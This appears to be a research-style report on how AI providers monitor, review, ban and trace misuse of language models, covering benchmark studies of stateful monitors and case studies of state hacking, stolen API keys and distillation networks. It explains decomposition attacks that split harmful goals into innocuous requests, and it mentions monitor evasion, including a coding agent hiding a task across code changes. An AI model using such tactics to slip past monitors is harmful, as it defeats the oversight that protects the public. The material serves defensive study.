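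Some monitors flag too many harmless runs wherever the threshold is set. Pramod and colleagues had their monitors score suspicion from 1 to 10, so harmless runs that score 10 are flagged even at the highest threshold. One of their monitors, when looking for instructions planted by outsiders, flagged at least 63% of harmless runs at every threshold that produced any flags.

Common summary scores can fail to show how much work a detector creates for reviewers. In *OrgForge-IT* (2026), a simulated search for employees who were harming their company, two models had the same F1 score, which combines precision and recall. One escalated three people for investigation and the other escalated 41. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) describes a defence that sent 68.5% of the test traffic to a reviewer, work that its error rates don't reflect.

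A provider can also let software act alone, an option missing from the argument. Automatic blocks need no reviewer, so the provider can still block dangerous answers when the review queue is long. It can also put the most serious cases first, so that a possible weapons case doesn't wait behind minor spam. The argument is stronger for bans and reports to the police, where a mistake harms the user more and a human check is more valuable. If software makes those decisions too, the provider avoids the review queue but may end up with a queue of appeals.

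### AI reviewers, account histories and more examples

Language models can do part of the reviewers' job. Kath and colleagues describe models that summarise long evidence and draft explanations of decisions. If a summary cut the time per case from five minutes to one, the 155 hours in the worked example would fall to 31. But a model that also decides cases is in effect another check, and it helps only to the extent that its mistakes differ from those of earlier checks.

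Judging an account by all its conversations together can also reduce false alarms. Suppose a user has 100 legitimate conversations in a month, each with an independent 0.1% chance of a false flag. The chance of three or more flags is about one in 6,600. Someone who makes five harmful requests, each with a 95% chance of detection, will almost certainly reach three. A rule that ignores accounts with fewer than three flags would remove most false alarms, but among a billion users like the first, it would still pick out about 150,000 innocent people a month.

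For the network administrator, however, the flags are not independent. Google's selected probe flagged 6.7% of harmless security questions in tests. At that rate, an administrator who asked 100 such questions would have a 97% chance of reaching three flags. Using account histories protects people who trigger a detector by accident, but it can hurt people whose legitimate work keeps triggering it. Account histories also miss an offender who spreads requests over many accounts.

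Rare kinds of misuse turn up more often as volume grows, which is one clear advantage for the provider. A scheme that appears once in 100 million conversations appears about once every ten days on a service with 10 million conversations a day, and ten times a day on one with a billion. The provider can train its detectors on these cases if it recognises them. But more data of the same kind may not help. Cunningham and colleagues trained their probe on only about a quarter of their examples because adding more did not improve it. The most useful examples are the ones the detector now misses, which are also the hardest to collect.

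### What more money can and can't buy

Computation is the easiest part to scale. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on a processor for language models, cites Anthropic's estimate that its newer weapons classifiers add about 1% to the computing needed to serve Claude Opus 4. *Escalate or Close* estimates that screening ten million short web requests a day would cost about $93,000 a year with Jev and $614,000 with a more expensive model. At the same prices, screening a billion requests a day would cost about $9 million and $61 million a year, respectively. Conversations are usually longer than web requests, so screening them would cost more.

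Pramod and colleagues point out that if a monitor rereads the whole conversation at each new message, its cost grows with the square of the conversation's length. Counting repeats, it reads 55 messages over a 10-message conversation and 5,050 over a 100-message one. A provider can limit this cost by checking less often or by keeping summaries of earlier messages.

Human review is a bigger expense than screening. *Escalate or Close* calculates that when 0.1% of legitimate requests go to a slower examiner, the examiner costs more than the screening once each examination costs more than three cents. Five minutes of an employee's time costs far more than that.

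A company can pay for more hours of ordinary review, but specialists are harder to find. Judging whether a laboratory procedure is routine or a step towards a weapon may take a specialist, and a company that suddenly needs 50 of them can't train them in a month. It can reserve the specialists it has for the most worrying cases, but then someone with less expertise has to decide which cases those are.

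Extra staff also don't settle ambiguous cases. In June 2025, OpenAI's software flagged a ChatGPT account, employees reviewed it, and the company banned it. OpenAI later told the Canadian government that its reviewers had not found credible and imminent planning, which it required before going to the police. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that, eight months after the ban, Canadian police alleged that the account's holder had killed eight people in the town of Tumbler Ridge. The reviewers had examined the right account but failed to predict what its holder would do.

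OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* cites this kind of uncertainty as a reason for human review, since software can pick up warning signs without fully capturing intent. After the shooting, the company said it would change its thresholds to refer similar cases to the police. Lowering the threshold might prevent a killing, but the company would also report more people who would never have hurt anyone, leaving the police to sort through the false alarms.

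Reviewers also can't always act fast enough. An agent can send stolen data to an attacker in seconds, and nobody can recall it. Keeping enough reviewers on duty to read every flag within minutes would be expensive, and the harm might still come first. For fast harms, the automatic check has to be good enough without human review.

### What the published counts show

Anthropic publishes half-yearly counts of banned accounts, appeals and overturned bans. The series starts in *Platform Security* (2025) and continues in editions of *System Trust and Reporting* from August 2025, January 2026 and July 2026.

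| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Overturned bans as a share of appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 3% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic banned nearly eight times as many accounts as in the previous six months, or about 63,000 a day. Spending five minutes reviewing each one would have taken about 650 people working full time, so software probably made most of these decisions. Limits on human review did not keep the number of bans down.

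Bans may have become less accurate. The number of overturned bans rose about 25-fold, and the share of appeals that succeeded roughly tripled. This is consistent with faster enforcement making more mistakes, but Anthropic may also have become more willing to grant appeals, or one faulty detector may have caused many of the wrongful bans. Appeals also add to the workload, since reviewing 398,000 of them at five minutes each would take about 180 hours a day.

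In early 2026, 0.4% of all bans were overturned, but only about 3.5% of banned accounts appealed, so that figure doesn't measure how many bans were wrongful. A scammer with a hundred disposable accounts has little reason to appeal, and an innocent user may move to another service instead.

The 11.4 million bans include some for reasons other than misuse. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* lists opening an account from an unsupported location as a ground for a ban, and someone who does that may only want help with homework. The descriptions published with the counts have also changed. In August 2025, Anthropic mentioned only breaches of its usage policy, but the 2026 editions add breaches of its terms of service and its rules on supported regions. Anthropic doesn't say how many bans fall under each, so the rise may partly reflect a wider definition.

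The total number of bans also counts accounts, not people. The suspect in the Tumbler Ridge shooting had opened a second ChatGPT account after her ban, and OpenAI discovered that account only when police named her, according to eWEEK's *OpenAI Discovers Mass Shooter's Secret ChatGPT Account*. A provider records ten bans if it catches the same person ten times, but only one if it misses every account after the first.

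A ban count also doesn't measure what share of misuse a provider catches. A total of 11.4 million could mean that Anthropic caught 95% of 12 million accounts misusing the service, or 10% of 114 million. If the count doubles, misuse may have doubled, the detectors may have improved, or the company may have started to enforce a rule it used to ignore.

OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* doesn't include comparable totals of bans and appeals, but it does include counts of the company's reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearinghouse for child sexual abuse material. OpenAI made 126,597 reports in the first half of 2026, up from 75,027 a year earlier. The same user or image can appear in several reports, so these are not counts of offenders. Anthropic made 15,079 reports in the first half of 2026, and about 84% came from matching uploaded images against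 a database of known abuse images. A low base rate affects matching much less than it affects judgments of intent, because matching rarely mistakes one image for another. However, matching finds only images already in the database.

European law requires more detailed figures, but these are also hard to compare. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains that one piece of content can lead to several recorded actions and that the company counts warnings under suspensions. Companies' reports on individual cases don't supply a rate either. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a network of accounts that posed as a dating agency to defraud young men in Indonesia, and Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) states that its cases are the most notable it found, not typical ones.

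Measuring recall directly would require reading millions of conversations. In the worked example, the first check misses 50 cases in a billion conversations. A random sample of unflagged conversations would therefore contain about one missed case per 20 million, and reading that many at five minutes each would take more than 1.6 million hours. The provider could sample more heavily from conversations that nearly triggered a flag, but it would then probably miss the misuse that its detectors score as harmless.

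## Harm divided among harmless-looking requests

Detectors score some misuse as harmless because each request looks harmless on its own. A fraudster who wants a remote job under a false identity may ask a chatbot for a cover letter on Monday and for help with interview questions on Thursday, just as honest applicants do. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) describes real cases of this kind. It also cites the man who blew up a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025, who had asked ChatGPT, among other things, whether fireworks were legal in Arizona.

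Researchers call this a decomposition attack. A user divides a harmful goal into requests that achieve it together, though none achieves it alone. Pramod and colleagues also express the idea in probabilities. If h is the harmful goal and m is the latest message, then:

P(h | m) ≈ 0, but P(h | m and all earlier messages) → 1

When a user divides a harmful task among harmless-looking requests, the latest message gives almost no evidence of the goal, but the whole history can make it nearly certain. A provider's ability to detect this misuse therefore depends on whether it judges messages one at a time or the whole history together.

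| Unit | What the provider examines | What can still escape |
|---|---|---|
| Message | One request or reply | A goal divided among several messages |
| Conversation | Everything in one session | A goal divided among several sessions |
| Account | All of one account's sessions | A goal divided among several accounts |
| Group of accounts | The sessions of accounts that the provider has linked | Work done with another company's model or on the user's own computer |

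An AI agent can also hand parts of a job to other agents, each with its own transcript. Monitoring each transcript separately is much like monitoring single messages. Pramod and colleagues suggest monitoring the coordinating agent, because its transcript contains every instruction it gives. This works only if the coordinator runs where the provider can see it.

### Why dual use is a different problem

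A reviewer who reads an account's complete record can recognise fraud that is hard to see in single requests, such as one person applying for the same job under five names. But an authorised test of a company's network and a break-in may produce the same record, with the same scans, working exploit and list of weaknesses. The record doesn't show whether the company gave permission, so the provider will remain unsure whether the goal is harmful, however many messages it reviews.

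The requests that make up a divided cyberattack often have legitimate uses too, so a provider may have to both connect the requests and judge the user's purpose. Evidence from outside the account's record can help the provider judge purpose, such as proof of employment that it checks before granting wider access.

### Monitors that use the history

Chen and colleagues proposed a simple form of stateful monitoring in *Monitoring decomposition attacks in LLMs with lightweight sequential monitors* (2025). As Pramod and colleagues describe it, at each new request a language model reads all the user's requests so far, estimates the probability that they serve a harmful goal, and halts the conversation if the estimate crosses a threshold. Chen and colleagues tested ten models as monitors on harmful tasks split into parts, after people had checked the splits. A small model with a carefully written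 prompt did better than reasoning models that cost far more to run. The monitors were worse at recognizing harm when unrelated harmless requests came between the parts.

Their scoring counted a flag on the first request as a full success, even though there was little to go on at that point. Pramod and colleagues, at Oxford, built their benchmark partly to measure the timing of flags properly. They took 582 harmful and 583 harmless request sequences from Chen's data and had Google's Gemma 4 write the agent's side of each conversation. A second set of transcripts covers injected instructions, where an outsider hides a command in something the agent reads, such as an email. With variants, the benchmark contains about 6,200 transcripts.

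The 17 monitor configurations differ in how much of the conversation they cover and in what they rate. Some rate the conversation's content or the intention behind it, and others rate what the agent is doing at that moment.

The main score is AUC, the area under the curve that plots recall against the false-positive rate as the threshold moves. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful transcript scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting as half. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect monitor scores 1. AUC doesn't depend on the base rate, so a monitor with a high AUC can still have very low precision on real traffic.

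The table gives results for four configurations that use Gemma 4 as the monitor. Recall is measured with at most 10% of harmless transcripts falsely flagged.

| Monitor | AUC, divided requests | Recall, divided requests | AUC, injected instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One message at a time, rates the action | 0.90 | 78% | 0.92 |
| Whole history, rates the content | 0.96 | 96% | 0.52 |
| Whole history, rates the action | 0.95 | 94% | 0.99 |
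| Whole history, quotes suspicious passages and then rates them | 0.95 | 93% | 0.99 |

The monitor that rates content did no better than chance on injected instructions because every transcript in that set contains a malicious command, even the harmless ones, where the agent ignores it. On divided requests, the same monitor did slightly better than the monitors that rate actions. These results are a good reason to rate actions when one monitor has to cover both threats, but they aren't evidence that rating content fails against divided requests.

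The history made more difference for divided requests. With it, the monitors missed 4% to 7% of harmful transcripts instead of 22%. It also raised the AUC for all nine models that Pramod and colleagues tested with and without it. Still, an AUC of 0.90 is surprisingly high for a monitor that sees one message at a time. If every step had looked harmless alone, that monitor should have scored near 0.5. In many transcripts, the agent does something plainly harmful well before the final step, so the benchmark is probably easier than a carefully divided task would be.

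Pramod and colleagues also reran nine of Chen's prompts, adding tool outputs to what the monitor read. With Gemma, AUC on divided requests ranged from 0.84 to 0.96. But with the four prompts that included worked examples, the monitor gave the top score to 10% to 31% of harmless transcripts, so it exceeded the 10% limit at any threshold. Asking the monitor to reason step by step made its output 49 to 80 times as long with Gemma and raised AUC slightly. With another model, Qwen3.6, the output was 38 to 113 times as long and AUC fell slightly.

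### The harm window

A monitor can flag the right transcript at the wrong time. A flag raised after data has been stolen is too late to prevent the theft, and flagging the opening question may interrupt someone who would never have done anything wrong. Pramod and colleagues therefore define a harm window, which opens when the agent first commits to a harmful step and closes when it carries out the overall goal.

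In one transcript of 72 messages, the agent drafts a phishing email at message 14 and starts sending it at message 25. It collects the passwords that come back, logs in, and sends the stolen data out at message 68. A flag is timely if it falls between messages 25 and 68, so one at message 14 would be early and one at message 71 late.

The best Gemma monitor placed its first flag inside the window in only half of the harmful transcripts with divided requests. The monitor that rates actions with the whole history did so in 43%, and the one that rates content did so in 17%. These figures overstate the monitors' performance because Pramod and colleagues chose each threshold after seeing the results. When they fixed the thresholds beforehand, the figures fell to 38%, 21% and 4%, respectively. Nearly all the misplaced flags were early. At its fixed threshold, the monitor that rates actions flagged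 74% of harmful transcripts too soon and fewer than 1% too late.

Many of the early flags were reasonable. Pramod and colleagues examined 21 of them and found that 18 were for preparation, such as drafting the phishing email, which their definition places before the window. Two were for steps that were already harmful, and only one had no basis. The monitor that rates content also lost credit because it often flagged the user's request one message before the agent acted on it, and the window can open only on an agent's message. Correcting for this raised its score from 17% to 41%.

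How much an early flag matters depends on what the provider does with it. If the provider sends the account to a reviewer, a flag on preparation may be useful. If the provider ends the conversation automatically, it also cuts off people whose preparation leads to nothing harmful, such as someone drafting a fake phishing email to train their company's staff.

The benchmark also includes conversations in which the agent refuses the first harmful step. With most models, the monitors that rate actions still flagged 28% to 48% of these because of what came before the refusal. The monitor that rates content usually flagged the refusal itself, since naming the suspected fraud can look like confirming it. Reviewers would then spend time on conversations where the model had already declined to help.

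Several features of the benchmark limit what it can show about real services. One Gemma model wrote the agent's messages and simulated every tool output. It was given the user's goal, so the transcripts may contain clues that real tools would not leave. Another language model, Claude Opus 5, marked where harm began, and a second model that marked 40 of the transcripts chose exactly the same message in 67.5% of them. The results also depend on the loose limit of 10% false flags. When the limit was 2%, no threshold met it for five of the six main combinations of monitor and threat on Gemma.

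Pramod and colleagues state that good results on their data are not evidence of robustness against someone trying to evade the monitor. They had a model reword finished transcripts to avoid detection, and it succeeded in at most 5 of 40 cases. However, the model could not change the agent's actions, as a real misuser could.

### Looking for the user instead of the request

In Pramod's benchmark, each project takes place in a single conversation. Brown and colleagues studied users who spread a project over many conversations. Their attacker uses a capable hosted model that refuses harmful requests and a weak open-weight model that refuses nothing. The attacker asks the hosted model questions that look harmless, then has the weak model assemble the answers. The provider's records may then contain nothing openly harmful, however long it keeps them.

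To measure what the attacker gains, they needed questions that the hosted model would refuse and the weak model would get wrong. They had GPT-4.1 write 4,800 candidates in biology and kept the ones that passed both tests and on which several capable models agreed about the answer. Only 50 remained. They then calculated uplift as the share of questions the attacker answers correctly with both models, minus the share the weak model answers correctly alone:

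Δ = r(attack) − r(weak)

GPT-5 got 1.3% of the questions right when asked directly, because it refused nearly all of them. When Brown and colleagues divided the questions, the attacker got 51% right. The score rose from 3% to 46% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only from 78% to 81% with o3-mini, which often answered the direct questions. Dividing requests therefore helped most against the models that refused most. However, the questions were multiple choice and no expert confirmed the answers, so the scores don't measure anyone's ability to do dangerous laboratory work.

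Detection from single prompts was weak. Llama Guard 3, an open-weight safety classifier, had an AUC of 0.60 on divided requests, compared with 0.71 on ordinary jailbreaks. After training on examples of the same attacks, its AUC rose to 0.76 and 0.89, respectively.

Brown and colleagues then built a monitor that judges users rather than single prompts. It scores each prompt as it arrives and stores the user's 30 most suspicious ones. At every new request, a language model reads the stored prompts together and decides whether the user is harmful. AUC rose only from 0.76 to 0.79 when the trained Llama Guard read the stored prompts, but from 0.71 to 0.86 when Llama 3 70B, a larger general-purpose model, read them. Storing more evidence seems to help mainly when the model reading it can work out how the prompts relate to each other.

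What a monitor stores also matters, because one that covers only a user's latest requests loses older evidence as new requests come in. The store of 30 keeps that evidence. Pramod and colleagues report a similar finding by Hills and colleagues (2026), who studied a coding agent that spread a hidden task over several code changes. Tracking how suspicion built up exposed the agent, but giving the monitor more history did not.

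Even the better monitor lost precision as the harmful share of a user's requests fell. Pramod and colleagues saw a much smaller effect when they mixed in harmless requests, with recall falling by one to five percentage points on Gemma. But they added fewer harmless requests, about one for every two gaps between harmful ones, while Brown's simulated users had histories of up to 400 prompts. Brown's prompts were also drawn at random from a pool. A real person's requests usually follow from one another, which could make a harmful project easier to recognise or a harmless one easier to rule out.

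The whole design assumes that the provider can connect a user's requests to one stable account.

### What it costs to keep the history

Storage is cheap if the provider keeps only a small selection of each user's prompts. If each prompt takes two kilobytes, storing thirty for each of 1.2 billion users would take 72 terabytes, which is little for a company with that many users. Complete transcripts of agents at work would take far more.

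Computation costs more, but a fixed-size store avoids the steep rise in cost from rereading the whole history at every request. For a user who sends 400 prompts, a store of 30 prompts cuts the monitor's total reading from 80,200 prompts to about 12,000, counting repeats. The provider can save more by running the larger model only when a new prompt enters the store.

Privacy is harder to protect through good engineering. For every user, the store would hold the 30 prompts that look worst out of context, and nearly all of these users would have done nothing wrong. A leak or court order would expose the questions people are least likely to want seen. Pramod and colleagues call a monitor "a surveillance mechanism over user interactions" and treat its false alarms as an ethical problem.

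Keeping only the scores and deleting the text would discard much of what stateful monitoring needs. Three low scores don't show that a cover letter, an interview script and a false address belong to the same fraud. As a compromise, a provider could keep short summaries, though these would still describe what the user did. A service such as OpenAI's Private Intelligence couldn't keep even summaries if the provider really stores no content.

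### The espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious activity on Claude Code, its programming agent. It investigated for ten days and concluded that a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it named GTG-1002, was using the agent to break into computer networks. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a handful of them.

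The campaign's operators divided the operation into technical tasks that each looked legitimate in isolation, and they presented this dual-use work as testing defences for security companies. Their own software tracked the operation and combined results from many sessions, so a reviewer who read one session might have seen only a routine security test.

Anthropic writes that the attack went on long enough to trigger detection. At its peak, the attack made thousands of requests, often several per second. No human team works that fast, though a security firm's automated testing might. The choice of targets and the handling of their data were stronger evidence of misuse, because a legitimate tester rarely works on 30 unrelated organisations at once and has little reason to sort their private data by its value to an intelligence service.

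Anthropic detected the campaign too late to protect the organisations that the group had already broken into. It gives no start date for the campaign, so outsiders can't calculate how long it ran unnoticed. During the investigation, the company banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. Afterwards it improved its classifiers for cyberattacks and began developing ways to detect autonomous attacks earlier.

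Outsiders questioned how much the AI had done. Anthropic estimated that Claude carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical work, but reported that it sometimes invented results, such as passwords that did not work. Jacob Klein, who leads the company's threat intelligence team, said that people had built the software around Claude and that this was the hardest part, according to CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. He thought the campaign would have taken a team of about ten without the AI. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, credited Anthropic for the disclosure but noted that outsiders did not know which tasks AI had sped up or how often people had to step in.

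Others, including the security researcher Kevin Beaumont, objected that defenders could not use the report because it contained no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that let other organisations check whether the same attackers have entered their systems. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* made the same objection. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared the indicators privately with technology firms and research labs. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, questioned the motive for publishing. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quotes him telling a US senator that the senator was being "played by people who want regulatory capture". Regulatory capture here means rules that favour the companies already in the lead.

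The attribution to China also rests largely on evidence that Anthropic has not published. Klein pointed to overlaps with the infrastructure and behaviour of known Chinese groups, to the choice of targets, and to the fact that the attackers kept office hours and took weekends off. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that a state group with access to private models would use an American service whose owner was likely to notice. She told CyberScoop that the attackers may have wanted to be seen. If so, catching them is weak evidence that Anthropic would catch a group that was trying to hide.

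## Tracing misuse to the people behind it

Tracing misuse means linking the activity to an account, and the account to the person or group behind it. When Anthropic blamed a Chinese state group for an espionage campaign in 2025, it claimed both that certain Claude accounts were used in the break-ins and that the group ran those accounts.

A provider can detect misuse without being able to trace it. If a hacker works through a stolen account, a classifier may recognise the intrusion at once, but the name and payment card on file belong to the victim. Outsiders can also name the people behind misuse that the provider has not detected. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on cases from December 2025 to August 2026, describes a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic that the company found only after a tip from the investigative project All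 Eyes on Wagner.

### Clues to who is behind an account

Much of the evidence is circumstantial. In its February 2026 threat report, OpenAI describes a few accounts used to write emails to US officials and analysts in the name of a Hong Kong consultancy. The users wrote their prompts in Simplified Chinese, which is standard on the mainland but not in Hong Kong, were active mostly during mainland business hours, and connected through VPNs, which hide a user's location. A real Hong Kong firm might employ people who fit this description, so OpenAI concluded only that the accounts "likely" originated in China.

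Technical infrastructure can be stronger evidence. Anthropic connected about 70 fake news sites to one Claude account because the sites all ran from a single deployment on shared servers. Their operator, a French advertising agency, had registered the domains within ten weeks. A shared commercial VPN address is much weaker evidence that two accounts are connected, since strangers use the same address. Payment cards can also connect accounts, but people who run large networks of accounts often use stolen or disposable virtual cards.

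A person's working habits can link their accounts even when the account details change. One man in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce false political news. The accounts could be linked because his script requested 15 headlines, three detailed stories and 15 image prompts every time. This kind of evidence gets weaker as attackers adopt the same tools. Several of the groups in Anthropic's report used PentAGI, a public framework for automated attacks, or something derived from it, and the activity of two unrelated people using the same framework may look alike.

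Some users reveal who they are. Scam workers in Cambodia asked ChatGPT for tax advice and gave their occupation as "scammer", according to OpenAI. Iranian propagandists hid their location from Anthropic with VPNs and foreign phone numbers, but named their institutions and roles in conversation. Users can lie about this, so Anthropic checked the claims against public sources.

Other companies can see parts of an operation that an AI provider can't. OpenAI started one of its investigations after a lead from Meta, and Anthropic found a Kenyan propaganda account after a tip from OpenAI about a returning offender. Investigators can also search for a model's output online. After one user generated a batch of seven tweets, OpenAI found six of them on X, each posted by a different account.

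Even good evidence may identify only the people hired to do the work. Anthropic identified the French agency but could not confirm which clients had paid for the articles. In another case, someone used Claude to recruit informants among people close to Uyghur fighters in Syria. Anthropic concluded, with only low confidence, that this person was a contractor for Chinese state security.

### What a ban achieves

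Banned users can return quickly. In May 2026, Anthropic banned the accounts behind a platform that let virologists use Claude from countries where the company doesn't offer it. The operator was back within days, and within weeks was developing the platform further through consumer subscriptions under new identities.

Sometimes a ban comes after the user already has what they wanted. A consultant in Mali used Claude to build the state intelligence service a surveillance system covering about 25 million SIM cards. Anthropic's ban ended Claude's help with the engineering, but the system ran on local models and kept working.

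Bans are more useful early in a project. Anthropic stopped several propaganda operations before they had found an audience. An investigation can also make a banned user's next account easier to recognise. After banning the Bangladeshi operator, Anthropic built detectors around his habits because it expected him to return. It does not say how often banned users come back, and it could count only those it recognised.

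### A year of banned accounts

In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) of Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and human investigators had found the accounts. The analysis included only banned accounts for which Anthropic knew enough about the users' actions to match them to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack techniques. The matching produced 13,873 observations.

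The three researchers gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, which combined the threat the user seemed to pose, how much the model contributed, and the harm that followed or could have followed. They added these parts instead of multiplying them so that working malware would still get a substantial score when nobody had found a victim. The score therefore measures how worrying a case is, not how likely the attack was to succeed.

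The share of the accounts at medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues see this as a sign that AI is helping attackers do more dangerous things, and they point to more requests for work inside networks the attackers had already entered. They acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise.

Even if the mix of attackers on the service never changed, the rise could occur if a riskier account's chance of entering the sample, relative to a low-risk account's, grew about 2.5-fold between the two halves. That would be a large change, but factors other than better detectors could contribute to it. Anthropic selected accounts with full records, and an attacker who has an agent break into a network may leave a fuller record than one who asks for a piece of code.

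Guru and colleagues also conclude that the number of attackers using AI is growing, but a rising share of risky accounts within a selected sample is not evidence of that. The 832 banned accounts also exclude attackers who hid successfully, and if the people who hide best are also the most dangerous, the sample understates the danger. Only 54 of the accounts, or 6.5%, used Claude to move from machine to machine inside a network. The sample covers only attackers whom Anthropic caught and could describe in detail, so the share among all attackers could be higher or lower.

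### Why skill is a poor clue

In its September report, Anthropic claims that sophistication has "stopped being a reliable signal of who is behind an operation", because AI now does work that once required a skilled team. Investigators used to treat sophistication as a sign of a well-funded group, often a state. One French-speaking activist, apparently working alone, targeted 42 organisations and got inside at least 14. A group that targeted about 50 organisations included two undergraduates at a university in Hunan.

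The study of banned accounts offers some support. *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), Anthropic's summary of the study, reports that the least skilled users employed about 16 different techniques on average and the most skilled about 20, so an investigator would learn little about a person's skill by counting techniques. But the study mainly compares skill with risk and doesn't test whether investigators can tell a state's hackers from criminals.

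Anthropic still sometimes treats sophistication as a clue to who is behind misuse. Its September report describes a user in China who gathered intelligence on microwave weapons. Anthropic judged the work "state-grade" partly because of its breadth and sophistication, but it also had other evidence, including the user's own account of being a defence intelligence writer. Targets are probably a better clue than skill. A model can supply skill that an attacker lacks, but he usually still has to go after the organisations that have what he or his employer wants.

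### Stolen keys and resold access

A program that uses a model through an API sends a key with each request. The key is a string of characters that identifies the customer to bill, and anyone who copies it can send requests as that customer. Anthropic's September report describes criminals linked to ShinyHunters, a group known for data theft and extortion, who took keys from companies they had broken into. They used one key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. The French-speaking activist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys, switching between them so that his requests blended in with the real owners' requests.

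In such cases, the provider can link the activity to an account, but the account belongs to the company whose key was stolen. Its history mixes the company's work with the thief's, which makes a harmful project harder to pick out. Banning the account would punish the company. Cancelling the key stops the thief unless he steals another, but it may also interrupt the company's products. Anthropic stresses that the thieves took all these keys from its customers' systems, not its own.

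Resellers cause a similar problem without any theft from the account holder. One account that Anthropic investigated relayed tens of thousands of messages between Claude and more than a dozen unrelated customers in a few days. One customer spent about an hour using Claude Opus 5 to draft a grant application for research on how orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, evade the immune system. The research could be used for medicine or weapons, and Anthropic does not claim that the researcher meant harm. To judge the purpose, a provider would want to know what else the researcher had asked, but the account's record mixed those requests with other customers'.

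A legitimate business can label its users for the provider, as OpenAI allows, but a reseller that exists to evade the provider's rules has no reason to.

### Networks of thousands of accounts

The largest account networks in Anthropic's report were used for distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Developers often do this legitimately with their own models, but Anthropic accuses seven Chinese companies of doing it covertly with Claude. Whether that is misuse depends partly on whether commercial loss counts as harm, though Anthropic also argues that the copied models gain dangerous abilities without Claude's safeguards.

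The last column of this table comes from dividing Anthropic's figures.

| Company accused | Accounts | Requests | Requests per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, at its daily peak | More than 3,500 | Nearly 3 million | About 860 |
| Zhipu, over ten days | 273 | About 771,000 | About 280 |
| Xiaomi, over 20 days | More than 1,500 | More than 400,000 | About 13 |
| Moonshot, over ten days | 5,380 | Almost 300,000 | About 6 |

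An account that sends 860 requests a day might attract attention, though some legitimate software sends more. Six a day is ordinary use, so a provider that looked at Moonshot's alleged accounts one at a time would find little unusual about their volume. It has to look for what the accounts have in common. Anthropic looks for irregular patterns in metadata, such as signs that accounts belong to the same proxy service, and tries to attribute the whole network to an organisation before acting. When it banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts it attributed to Alibaba, the traffic soon moved to a second pool.

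Some accounts in Alibaba's alleged network also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so one account may serve several organisations. The person who wrote a request may not know that Claude answered it. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot silently forwarded its customers' questions to Claude and presented the answers as its Kimi model's. If one of those customers sent a request intended to cause harm, Anthropic could trace it to Moonshot's network but would need Moonshot's records to identify the customer.

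Anthropic attributes these campaigns to the companies with high confidence, but it competes with them, and outsiders can't check most of its evidence. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) notes that a US intelligence advisory also named six Chinese firms and that Beijing rejected its claims.

### Missing records and other companies' models

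Some business customers pay for zero data retention, which means the provider doesn't keep the content of their requests. A hospital or law firm may have good reasons to want this, but the platform for virologists used it to hide what its users were asking. A classifier still blocked an application to fund research that could make the chikungunya virus more transmissible. Investigators could then learn about the platform partly because its developers did their own work through other accounts without zero retention. After the ban, the platform's users kept reaching Claude through partners with zero retention.

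Anthropic concludes that safe access to advanced biology requires keeping some data, which is reasonable for a field where one missed case could be catastrophic. The argument is weaker for keeping everyone's conversations, because most kinds of misuse do far less damage.

A provider also has no record of what people do with models that run elsewhere. In October 2025, a ChatGPT user whom OpenAI linked to Chinese law enforcement asked for help planning a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, the Japanese politician who became prime minister. The model refused. Weeks later, the same user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had gone ahead without ChatGPT. Other reports the user submitted described covert operations with hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts, supported by local copies of the open-weight models DeepSeek and Qwen.

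OpenAI found hashtags and memes online that matched the status report, though hardly anyone had viewed them. It could trace this much only because the user came back and described the work. If he had used Qwen to edit his reports, OpenAI would have known only about one refused request. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), which introduces the February report, concludes more generally that attackers may use different models at different stages. Companies can combine what they know, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in Kenya, but this doesn't cover open-weight models that run on other people's machines.

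### Checking who customers are

In April 2025, OpenAI introduced identity verification for organisations that use its API, and required it for access to some advanced models. According to IT Brew's *OpenAI’s API verification for orgs a ‘first step,’ say analysts*, verification requires a government identity document from a supported country, and each document can verify only one organisation every 90 days.

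The 90-day limit makes large networks of accounts harder to build. If every account had to pass such a check, someone who wanted 5,000 accounts at once would need 5,000 documents. A ban would also keep people out for longer, because they would need someone else's document to return. Sean McHale, a technology consultant, compared the scheme to the know-your-customer rules that cryptocurrency businesses follow to prevent money laundering.

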